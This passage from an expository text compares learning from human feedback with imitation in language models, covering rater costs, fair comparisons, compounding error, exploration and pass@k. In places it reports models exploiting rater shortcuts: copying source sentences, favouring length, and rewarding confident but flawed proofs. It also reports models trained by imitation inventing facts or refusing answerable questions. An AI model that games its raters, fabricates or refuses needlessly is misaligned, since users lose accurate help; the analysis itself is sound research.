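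Collecting the judgements took little time or money. Contractors answered an average question in three to five seconds, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. For the Atari games in the same study, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgements took about five hours of work, which would cost \$36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about \$25.

Some clips were hard to judge. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, and the researchers suspect that short clips of that game are confusing. A rater watching two seconds of play may not be able to tell whether a move was clever. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent learned better from human judgements than from the game's score. The standard algorithm struggled to learn from the score because it rarely passed another car by chance, whereas raters gave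 credit for getting closer to one.

The backflip example supports the claim that people can judge what they cannot do, although a video can still demonstrate what a backflip looks like. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes teaching a simulated agent a backflip from one video and human ratings, and compares the result with the method of Christiano and colleagues, using 350 annotations for each. The video contains no joint forces to copy, and the method still needed ratings and reinforcement learning to produce the movement. Neither study shows whether feedback beats imitation when demonstrations are available. That comparison is harder for tasks like summarization, where people can both write and judge the output.

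### Raters who liked copied sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. In their easier tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction in a happy or vividly descriptive style. Raters, who could recognize cheerful writing when they read it, picked the best of four continuations. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. For happiness, they also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained to score well on a program that detects positive reviews.

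The results for summarization were different. The researchers collected 60,000 choices on each of two datasets, one of Reddit posts and one of CNN and *Daily Mail* news articles. They then asked raters to compare summaries from several sources.

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback model preferred to the human summary | 96% | 84% |
| Feedback model preferred to the supervised model | 97% | 80% |
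| Feedback model preferred to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences preferred to the human summary | 97% | 89% |

The bottom two rows show that a simple rule did even better than the feedback model, despite the model's strong results in the top two. The model had learned something close to that rule. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, though it chose which ones to copy and tended to skip greetings and other preamble.

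Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters favoured copying. The first is that they had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true to its source. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset, 26 and 29 of the feedback model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 of the supervised model's. This doesn't explain why raters also preferred copying to summaries that people had written. The second explanation is that raters can work faster if they mostly check whether sentences appear in the source. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired raters only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

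If that is right, judging was easy partly because the raters were judging something easier than quality. Judgements that take less effort can also be less reliable, and a developer who measures only the effort will miss the loss in reliability.

A year later, several of the same researchers returned to the question in the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues discussed earlier. They trained their labellers much more closely, but these labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human summary. The researchers then examined 143 of the comparisons themselves. In 20 of them, the labellers had strongly favoured the copied sentences, mostly for good reasons. Thirteen of the 20 human summaries left out a key point, often because news sites write these "highlights" for readers who have already seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in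 the article.

On Reddit posts, however, the closely trained labellers rated simple copying poorly, whereas the earlier raters had preferred it to the human summary 97% of the time. The shortcut therefore seems to explain the earlier Reddit result well, while bad human summaries seem to explain at least part of the news result. In either case, a rating above the human reference means little until someone has checked the reference's quality.

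### Better than the posters' own summaries

With that history, Stiennon and colleagues put a great deal of effort into managing their labellers. They sent comparisons out in large batches instead of continuously, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback, and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. On one subset of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

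Labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones that the Reddit posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times that size 43% of the time. A perfect imitator of the posters would score about 50%, so the large supervised model did slightly worse than the people it copied, while the small feedback model did better. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better still. Labellers gave its summaries the top mark, seven out of seven, 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for those of the supervised model of the same size.

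Length accounts for some of this, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. To separate out the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the preferred summary from which policy wrote it and the ratio of the two lengths, and then set the lengths equal. After this correction, labellers would still prefer the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time, about five points less than before. Differences in length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised learning at that size. Copying explained none of it, since the feedback model shared slightly fewer word pairs with the posts than the supervised model did (46.0% against 48.9%).

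This is the strongest early evidence that feedback can make a model better than the people whose examples it learned from, but those people were unselected Reddit posters. If the labellers had spent their thousands of hours writing summaries instead of only comparing them, the supervised model would have had much better examples to copy. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a baseline trained on such summaries, but say it was prohibitively expensive.

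### What a judgement costs

An OpenAI group with many of the same members ran the missing comparison on a small scale. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had one team of trained labellers both write summaries of passages from novels and compare model-written ones. They started from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters and varied the mixture of demonstrations (the labellers' own summaries) and comparisons. A demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a comparison took 1.8, which allows a rough estimate of the labour behind each mixture.

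| Labels | Estimated labour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | Baseline for the row below |
| 5,000 demonstrations + 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | About as good |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | Baseline for the row below |
| 10,000 demonstrations + 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | Clearly better |

For the same number of labels, comparisons had no advantage over demonstrations in the smaller experiment but a clear one in the larger. Each additional demonstration helped less, and comparisons became more useful to add once the model could already write a decent summary. This supports doing the stages in the usual order and not skipping the demonstrations. In both experiments, the mixtures with comparisons took about a third fewer hours.

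The threefold difference in speed comes partly from reading each passage once for several comparisons. A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 to compare two. A single comparison therefore took 4 minutes including reading, about 40% less than the 6.5 minutes for writing a summary. Wu and colleagues reduced this to 1.8 minutes per comparison by having the labeller make three comparisons among three summaries of the same passage. These give somewhat less information than three independent comparisons, because a labeller who prefers A to B and B to C will rarely prefer C to A. The researchers also tried having one labeller write several summaries of a passage, but stopped because the summaries were too similar. Sharing the reading time therefore works better for comparing than for writing, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than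 the threefold ratio suggests.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the SFT model of the same size in 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The second result compares a small model trained to follow instructions with a much larger one trained on neither demonstrations nor feedback, so it doesn't show whether feedback works better than imitation.

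The 73.4% figure does compare the two stages, but they used very unequal amounts of data. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model on about 13,000 demonstrations. The final model also drew on their 33,000 rankings, which yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Nobody knows how well the SFT model would have done if the same labour had gone into more demonstrations.

The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the one trained on the contractors' 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers think the public collections contained too many questions with short, checkable answers and too few of the open-ended requests that customers send.

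A fair comparison of imitation with RLHF would have to hold labeller time equal, since developers must choose how to spend it. It would also have to hold the amount of data equal, because an hour yields more comparisons than demonstrations. Both models should start from the same pretrained model. Their answers should be of similar length, or the analysis should correct for length, as the Reddit experiment showed. The judge should be independent of the reward, because a policy trained to please a group of raters has an advantage when the same group marks the result. Ziegler and colleagues called that kind of evaluation "perilous" in their own study.

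| Experiment | Labeller time | Number of labels | Starting model | Answer length | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Unequal | Unequal | Same | Similar | Same labelling service |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Unequal | Unequal | Same at 6.7 billion parameters | Corrected afterwards | Same team, checked against researchers |
| Wu and colleagues | About a third less for feedback | Equal | Same | Raters told to allow for it | Same team |
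| Ouyang and colleagues | Unequal | Unequal | Same | No correction in the 73.4% | Original team, plus a separate one |

No experiment in the table meets all five conditions. The closest, on novels, tested one task and one model size, and found no advantage per label at 10,000 labels but a clear one at 20,000. The large margins in the other studies measure how much a supervised model improves when a developer adds a lot of human judgement, but they overstate how much of that improvement comes from judging rather than from the extra work.

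### A book nobody has read, a proof nobody can follow

Judging saves a smaller share of a labeller's time when the question takes longer to understand. Wu and colleagues found that a labeller took more than 12 hours to read a full book and a little over an hour to summarise it. If someone who had read the book needed a quarter of an hour to compare two summaries, then, including the reading, judging would take 12.25 hours and writing a summary about 13, a saving of about 6%.

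They got round this by not having anyone read the book. A program split the novel into passages, and the model summarised each one, then summarised the summaries, and so on until a single short text remained. At every level, labellers judged a summary only against the text the model had been given. One such task took less than a fiftieth of the time a whole book would.

The labellers lost the context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. It is clear from the chapter, but not from the passage alone, that the request is for a dance, and the model's summary described a proposal of marriage. A labeller who sees only the passage can't catch this mistake. The problem gets worse towards the top of the tree, where the input is made up of summaries that already contain errors, and labellers agreed with one another less when that input was less coherent.

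To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues had two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write their own summaries, and grade the models'. The largest model trained with feedback clearly beat the largest one trained by imitation. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven and just over 15% scored five, but on average its summaries were much worse than the labellers' own. Training on the upper levels of the tree worked no better than training on one small part near the bottom, though the researchers list several possible causes besides poor judgements.

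A long mathematical proof is harder to judge than a robot's backflip. A failed backflip is obvious, but a failed proof can look exactly like a successful one except in a single line. If a proof has 200 steps and a careful reader judges each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, she will get all 200 right only about 13% of the time. An expert can often check a short proof that she would never have found, but finding the mistake in a long one can take as much skill as finding the argument.

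A rater comparing two proofs has to prefer one even if both contain an error, and will probably choose the one that is clearer or sounds more confident. A reward model trained on such choices learns to reward presentation. Proofs written in a formal language avoid this problem because a program can check every step, but someone must still make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

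Even on short, ordinary texts, judging gets harder as the model gets better. Labellers in the Reddit study agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a loosely sampled summary from the supervised model and the poster's own. On the hardest, between two summaries sampled from the same feedback-trained policy, agreement fell to about 65%. A developer needs judgments on these hard pairs to repeat the loop. With $p$ at 0.3 in the formula above, one round of picking gains about 15 percentage points when $q$ is 0.85, but only about 6 when $q$ is 0.65.

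More labour can recover some of the lost reliability. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and researchers who discussed a comparison agreed with each other about 95% of the time. But three labellers cost three times as much as one, which roughly cancels the saving from using comparisons, since a demonstration cost about three times as much as a comparison.

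### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

Imitation can sometimes produce a model that does better than the people it imitates, which weakens the case for feedback. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the moves in transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. They prove that low-temperature sampling can produce this effect. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options. At temperature $T$, the sampling program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

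Suppose that in some position the players find the best move 40% of the time and play each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that imitates them exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ the probabilities are squared before rescaling, and the best move rises to $0.16/(0.16 + 6 \times 0.01)$, or 73%. As $T$ approaches zero, the model plays it every time. This works because the players make different mistakes, which cancel out much as they would in a vote. If 60% of the players instead chose the same bad move, the model would always play that move as $T$ approached zero.

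How much this effect matters for language depends on how many of the demonstrators' mistakes are shared. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from all their models at temperature zero in the final tests, so the supervised model that scored 43% already had whatever benefit the effect could bring. Wu and colleagues tried several temperatures on their 6-billion-parameter imitation model and got the best summaries at 0.6 rather than zero. One possible reason, seen in the news highlights, is that editors who assume the reader has seen the headline all leave out the same fact. Averaging cannot restore that fact, but a labeller comparing two summaries can mark the omission down. Good summaries also differ from writer to writer, whereas many chess players who find the best move play the same one, so it is less clear what the most likely summary represents. Zhang and colleagues refute the general claim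 that a model cannot exceed its demonstrators by imitation, but their result leaves the errors that demonstrators share for feedback to correct.

A more practical objection is that the demonstrator no longer has to be a person. The developers of Muse Glimmer 30B, as described earlier, took training examples from the reinforcement learning runs of a larger model. Producing such an example takes some computing but none of the 6.5 minutes a labeller spends writing one, so the 2021 labour figures do not establish which method is cheaper. A model can also act as the judge, which makes comparisons cheaper too.

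Cheap demonstrations from a stronger model still depend on judging, however. Someone had already paid for the scores used to select Muse Glimmer's examples, and the smaller model benefited from that judging by imitating the examples. This works only while there is a better model to copy, so the developer of the strongest model has to get better answers another way.

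## Trying alternative answers and learning from one's own mistakes

A developer with no better model to copy can have their own model try several answers to each prompt and reinforce the ones that score well. Exploration means producing answers other than the most likely one so they can be scored. Nobody has to write the better answer in advance, but the model has to produce it at least once.

### One update by hand

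Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt. It gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3, and C with probability 0.1. A earns a reward of 0, B earns 0.5, and C earns 1, so the best answer is also the rarest. The average reward is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.25$.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Push on the logit from the policy gradient | Push from imitating B |
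|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.075 | +0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | +0.075 | −0.1 |

The policy gradient moves each answer's logit by its probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

For A, the expected change in the logit is $0.6 \times (0 - 0.25) = -0.15$. For B it is $0.3 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = 0.075$, and for C it is also $0.1 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.075$, because C's reward is further above the average but C is sampled less often. SFT doesn't use the rewards. If a contractor has demonstrated B, the SFT update raises B's logit by $1 - 0.3$ and lowers the others by their own probabilities, which makes C, the best answer, less likely.

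Imitation still does better at first. After one step of size 1 in these directions, the average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.38 with imitation, but only to 0.28 with the policy gradient. Repeated imitation, however, makes the model write B every time, for a reward of 0.5. The policy gradient starts pushing B down once the average reward passes 0.5, and the model moves towards writing C every time, for a reward of 1. If the contractor had demonstrated C, imitation would have reached that reward sooner.

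The calculation uses exact averages, but a real training run uses only the answers it samples. With four samples, C fails to appear 66% of the time. If the samples are two As and two Bs, subtracting the group's mean reward lowers A's logit, raises B's, and leaves C's unchanged. A developer can make C more likely to appear by drawing more samples or raising the temperature. At a temperature of 2, C's probability rises from 10% to 19%, though in a real model a higher temperature also makes many rare bad answers more likely.

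### Ruling out a wrong rule

Demonstrations also lack a direct signal that an answer is bad, as Answer A shows. Goldberg (2023) argues that such a signal makes a large difference in learning theory. If a learner sees only correct examples, a careless or hostile teacher can leave out the ones that would correct a false idea. But a learner that proposes its own answers can test the idea, and a teacher who replies truthfully has to reveal that it is false.

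A model that learns to name leap years from correct examples such as 1996, 2004 and 2024 may settle on the rule "any year divisible by four". Every real leap year fits this rule, so no correct example can contradict it. But a model that follows the rule will eventually name 1900, which was not a leap year, and a single rejection of that answer refutes the rule.

Demonstrations do offer indirect evidence, since a learner could notice that 1900 never comes up, but this takes many examples. If demonstrators picked at random among the 76 years from 1800 to 2100 that are divisible by four, there would be about a 27% chance that any given year was missing after 100 demonstrations.

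Negative feedback can correct a mistake only after the model makes it. Goldberg's argument also depends on the teacher being truthful, and a reward model fitted to raters' choices may not be. It is uncertain how much negative feedback helps in practice. In the code experiment by Askell and colleagues described earlier, a model that had also learned from failed programs was no better at picking out working ones. Goldberg treats the argument as only part of the reason for reinforcement learning, and he uses that term for any method with an external scorer, so his argument supports feedback in general rather than a particular algorithm.

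### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

Another argument for letting a model act comes from robotics. Someone who demonstrates how to steer a car keeps it near the middle of the road. A learner that copies the steering almost perfectly will still sometimes drift to the edge, where it has no examples to follow, so it steers badly and drifts further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much a learner's errors can add up, building on an earlier result by two of them. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and a task has $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. An error can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the learner's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most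 $T^2\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that is 10. If each error affected only the step where it happened, the bound would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1.

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), aims for the lower figure. It starts with ordinary imitation. The learner then acts, and the expert marks the right action for each situation the learner reached. These corrections join the dataset, the learner trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The method limits the extra loss to roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small if the expert can get the car back on course within a few steps, but if a single error ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The two values of $\varepsilon$ also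 differ, because DAgger's is the error rate in the situations the learner visits, which may be harder than the demonstrator's. In tests on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, the method did better than earlier approaches.

The equivalent problem in language is exposure bias, which arises because SFT gives the model no practice at continuing its own text. If the model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 partway through a calculation, a dataset of correct solutions has no examples of what should come next. Ross and colleagues cite a constructed case in which a predictor trained on correct previous outputs has to rely on its own. By their formula, the predictor makes about 4.7 errors on average over 100 steps at an error rate of 0.001. Errors add up this way if one wrong output makes all the following ones wrong until a second error happens to cancel the first.

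DAgger is still imitation, because the expert supplies the right action and there is no reward. So compounding error is a reason to train a model on its own text, apart from any help this gives in retaining older skills, but it does not by itself justify using scores. Scores are convenient because a contractor would find it tedious to give the correct next word at every point of a faulty answer. On-policy distillation gets those corrections from a teacher model instead, while reinforcement learning needs only a score at the end.

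### When copying is good enough

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that the argument carries over to language models. A driver who sees the edge of the road can steer away from it, but a language model can only add text to what it has already written. Unless it can backtrack, they point out, it's hard to see how it would learn to recover from its mistakes. If a model has told the user that Apollo 11 landed in 1968, practice at continuing from that sentence doesn't help much.

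The quadratic figure also assumes that a model can lose points at every step. Most answers from a language model get a single mark, so a failure loses at most one point however early it happens. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the classical bound in a more general form, $R \times H \times \varepsilon$, where $R$ is the largest total reward and $H$ is the number of steps. With a pass-or-fail mark and 100 tokens, the bound is 0.1 rather than 10. With 5,000 tokens it is 5, which guarantees nothing because the model can lose at most one point.

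Foster and colleagues then show that a different analysis can remove the length altogether. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner is choosing among. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the reward is pass or fail, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The shortfall is then at most 0.0085, whether the answers have 100 tokens or 10,000. (A real network can represent vastly more than 1,000 policies, so the example only shows how the formula behaves.)

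The proof uses the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an answer, instead of at a single step. Until they first disagree, the two have written the same text, so this probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. Demonstrations that show only the expert's situations are therefore enough to estimate it. A longer demonstration also contains more evidence about the expert, so under the right conditions the error rate per step falls enough to offset the extra length, whereas the classical argument holds that rate fixed as the task gets longer.

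The conditions matter:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as the networks behind language models do.
- The fast improvement with $n$ needs a deterministic expert. If the expert's choices vary, as a writer's do, halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.
- With a varying expert and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length again. No amount of interaction with the expert avoids this in every case.

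The results of Foster and colleagues' experiments on control fit the theory well. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, had a fresh network of the same design imitate it, and varied the length of the task. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with length in a simulated walking task or the Atari game *BeamRider*. It did grow with sequence length in a language task, where the model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

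Language models often don't meet the condition that the learner can represent the expert. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned small pretrained models on competition mathematics. Training on human-written solutions cut the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 22.6% to 8.0%, and from 30.3% to 7.2% on easier school problems from another dataset. Solutions from a larger model did not help either, while on-policy reinforcement learning improved the results on both datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that people skip intermediate steps that a small model can't fill in. A model's own solutions contain only steps it can already write. As in most such comparisons, the source of the answers and the training signal both changed, so their effects can't be separated.

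### Models that can go back

Swamy and colleagues' objection assumes that the model cannot correct what it has already written. Reasoning models write long working before they answer, and a checker usually marks only the answer. If such a model detects in its tenth line that the third was wrong, it can start again. The mistake then adds some tokens instead of losing the whole reward, which makes $u$ in DAgger's guarantee small.

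A model's own mistakes are useful for training because a polished solution contains no errors and therefore no examples of correcting one. A developer can collect demonstrations that include false starts, but the demonstrator's false starts may not resemble the model's. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a 4-billion-parameter model used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per response after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.3 times before it. But when they inserted such words into the original model's text, the fixed rules they tried did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's choices.

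Models that act over many steps, such as coding agents, are even closer to the robotics setting. They edit files, run tests and read the results, and an early mistake can lead to situations that no demonstrator would have been in. They can also seek out information. Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which one state reveals the expert's goal. The expert already knows the goal and never visits that state, so neither ordinary imitation nor DAgger makes use of it, while a learner that deliberately explores solves the problem almost at once. Similarly, a programmer who knows a codebase might go straight to the faulty line, and an agent that copied her would never learn to run the tests first.

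Foster and colleagues call this example "somewhat contrived", and their walking task shows that imitation can stay reliable over long sequences of actions. Still, the case for learning from mistakes is stronger for agents than for a chatbot that writes one short reply, because an agent can make a mistake and then recover from it.

### Why imitation still comes first

Exploration can only find answers that the model sometimes writes. If a good answer has a probability of 0.1, 99.9% of batches of 64 samples will contain it. If its probability is 0.0001, only 0.6% of batches will contain it, and the model would need to generate about 6,900 samples to have a 50% chance of producing it.

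When every answer in a batch fails, the model learns nothing from that batch. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore have no effect on the model, even though it has the most to learn from them. Huang and colleagues save computing time by dropping samples whose scores barely differ from their group's average. These samples come mostly from prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

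SFT avoids this problem by making reasonable answers likely enough for sampling to find them. The demonstrations needn't be the best possible answers. In the worked example, imitating B raised the average reward quickly, and the model could then explore for something better. But the developer has to stop SFT in time, because each further step of imitating B makes C rarer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) that developers can sometimes skip supervised fine-tuning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the approach as applying reinforcement learning to a base model, which has only been pretrained, and reinforcing whatever reasoning works. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek used two pass-or-fail rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for following the required format, and did not grade the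 reasoning itself. The format reward helps when every answer to a problem is wrong, because some answers may still follow the format while others don't, and the ones that do can be reinforced.

Skipping SFT works when the pretrained model already succeeds often enough. Zhang and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base. This raised its accuracy from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 10.0% to 19.3% on problems from four years of AIME, a much harder American school competition. To solve 10% of the AIME problems before this training, the model had presumably already learned by imitating a good deal of worked mathematics in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that open projects on programming and on questions about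 images usually start from a model with some instruction tuning, because training directly from the pretrained model is unstable and less effective.

### New solutions, or old ones more often

If exploration needs a success to start from, reinforcement learning may only make a model more consistent at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

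| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 0.02 | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who asks once, but it can no longer solve the second problem. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

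A wrong argument can end in the right number, so lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model and the trained model had each answered 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, though this check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions to each.

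Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned by SFT from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The SFT model beat its base model at every number of attempts, which the models trained with reinforcement learning did not. This is the opposite of the usual view that imitation limits a model and exploration lets it go further. But the SFT model had a strong teacher, which reinforcement learning had helped to produce.

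Whether a solution counts as new also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct proof given enough samples. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in two, the base model would probably already have produced that answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, although few users would ever have seen it. Yue and colleagues also tested only particular training recipes, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they suggest that longer training, better exploration and interaction over several turns might give a different result.

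Cai and colleagues summarise the replies. Some studies mark the reasoning as well as the final answer and reach more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning. Others, such as ProRL (2025), report that longer, carefully controlled training does extend the range of problems a model can solve. In Cai and colleagues' own experiments on five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. Cai and colleagues then tried a method that uses 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability. A teacher provides worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge, the model imitates them, and reinforcement learning follows. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than at the start. The teacher's solutions may account for much of this gain, so it is better evidence for alternating imitation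 with reinforcement learning than for exploration alone.

In a study that appeared in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined what the training had changed within each answer. If reinforcement learning only made the base model's likely answers more likely, sampling from the base model in a way that favours those answers should have the same effect. They tested this with a method called power sampling. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.35 to 3.5 points for three base models, well short of the gain from training, and did not consistently improve accuracy on AIME.

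They then let the base model write, inserting the trained model's most likely next token only where it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of token positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement gave 14.7%, so most of the improvement beyond 13.2% came from the trained model's choices rather than from committing to the most likely token. Inserting the trained model's tokens also lengthened the answers from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly the length of the trained model's answers.

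The base model could write 96% of each improved answer itself, which supports the view that the ability was already there. But at the remaining points the trained model picked tokens that the base model would usually not have picked, and making the base model favour its most likely tokens more strongly did not recover them. Sampling can still occasionally produce a less likely token, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the base model would have found the same solutions with enough attempts. It does suggest that training need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve as much as it did here. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, though using the mixture means running both models for every token.

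## Why copying correct answers can teach a model to make things up

A correct demonstration can teach a model to make things up if it states a fact that the model never learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, made this argument in a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023, which is recorded in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, had made a similar point in December 2021. Goldberg restated Schulman's version in April 2023 and rated it above his own argument from negative feedback. He thinks it shows that developers must use reinforcement learning for some questions, because supervised training on them "teaches the model to lie".

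### The Han Solo question

Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts from its training text, according to the news site The Decoder. In this view, fine-tuning teaches the model how to use the graph. If a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains that fact, the model learns to report facts it has stored. Another demonstration might give "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the graph lacks that fact, the update still raises the probability of "Solo", which gives the model practice at answering without the relevant fact.

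Goldberg describes two possible outcomes. The model might memorise this one answer, which is harmless but not very useful, since developers want it to handle questions outside the dataset. Or it might generalise and learn to produce a plausible name whether or not it has one stored, and this problem gets worse as the training generalises better.

The mirror case arises when the demonstrator is the ignorant one.

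| | Demonstrator gives the answer | Demonstrator writes "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the fact** | Practice at reporting knowledge | Practice at withholding it |
| **Model lacks the fact** | Practice at inventing | Practice at admitting ignorance |

Contractors can't tell which row a question belongs in, because nobody gives them a list of what the model knows. Adding some "I don't know" answers to the dataset doesn't solve this. Suppose the model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and contractors write "I don't know" for 10% of them, regardless of what the model knows. The SFT loss is lowest when the model abstains on 10% of the questions it can answer and 10% of those it can't. It then withholds 7 answers it knows, correctly says "I don't know" 3 times, and invents 27 answers. Schulman said that imitation can teach a model to express uncertainty but not when to do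 so.

The mismatch remains if a stronger model writes the answers instead of contractors. Schulman expected a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers to fabricate more, because it would copy confident statements of facts that it had not learned itself. Goldberg adds that, by copying ChatGPT's refusals, the small model might refuse questions it could have answered.

He limits the argument to requests for knowledge. When a user supplies a document and asks for a summary, the prompt contains everything the model needs, so demonstrations work well. The argument also doesn't apply to fiction, where the model is supposed to make things up.

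### What a penalty for wrong answers does

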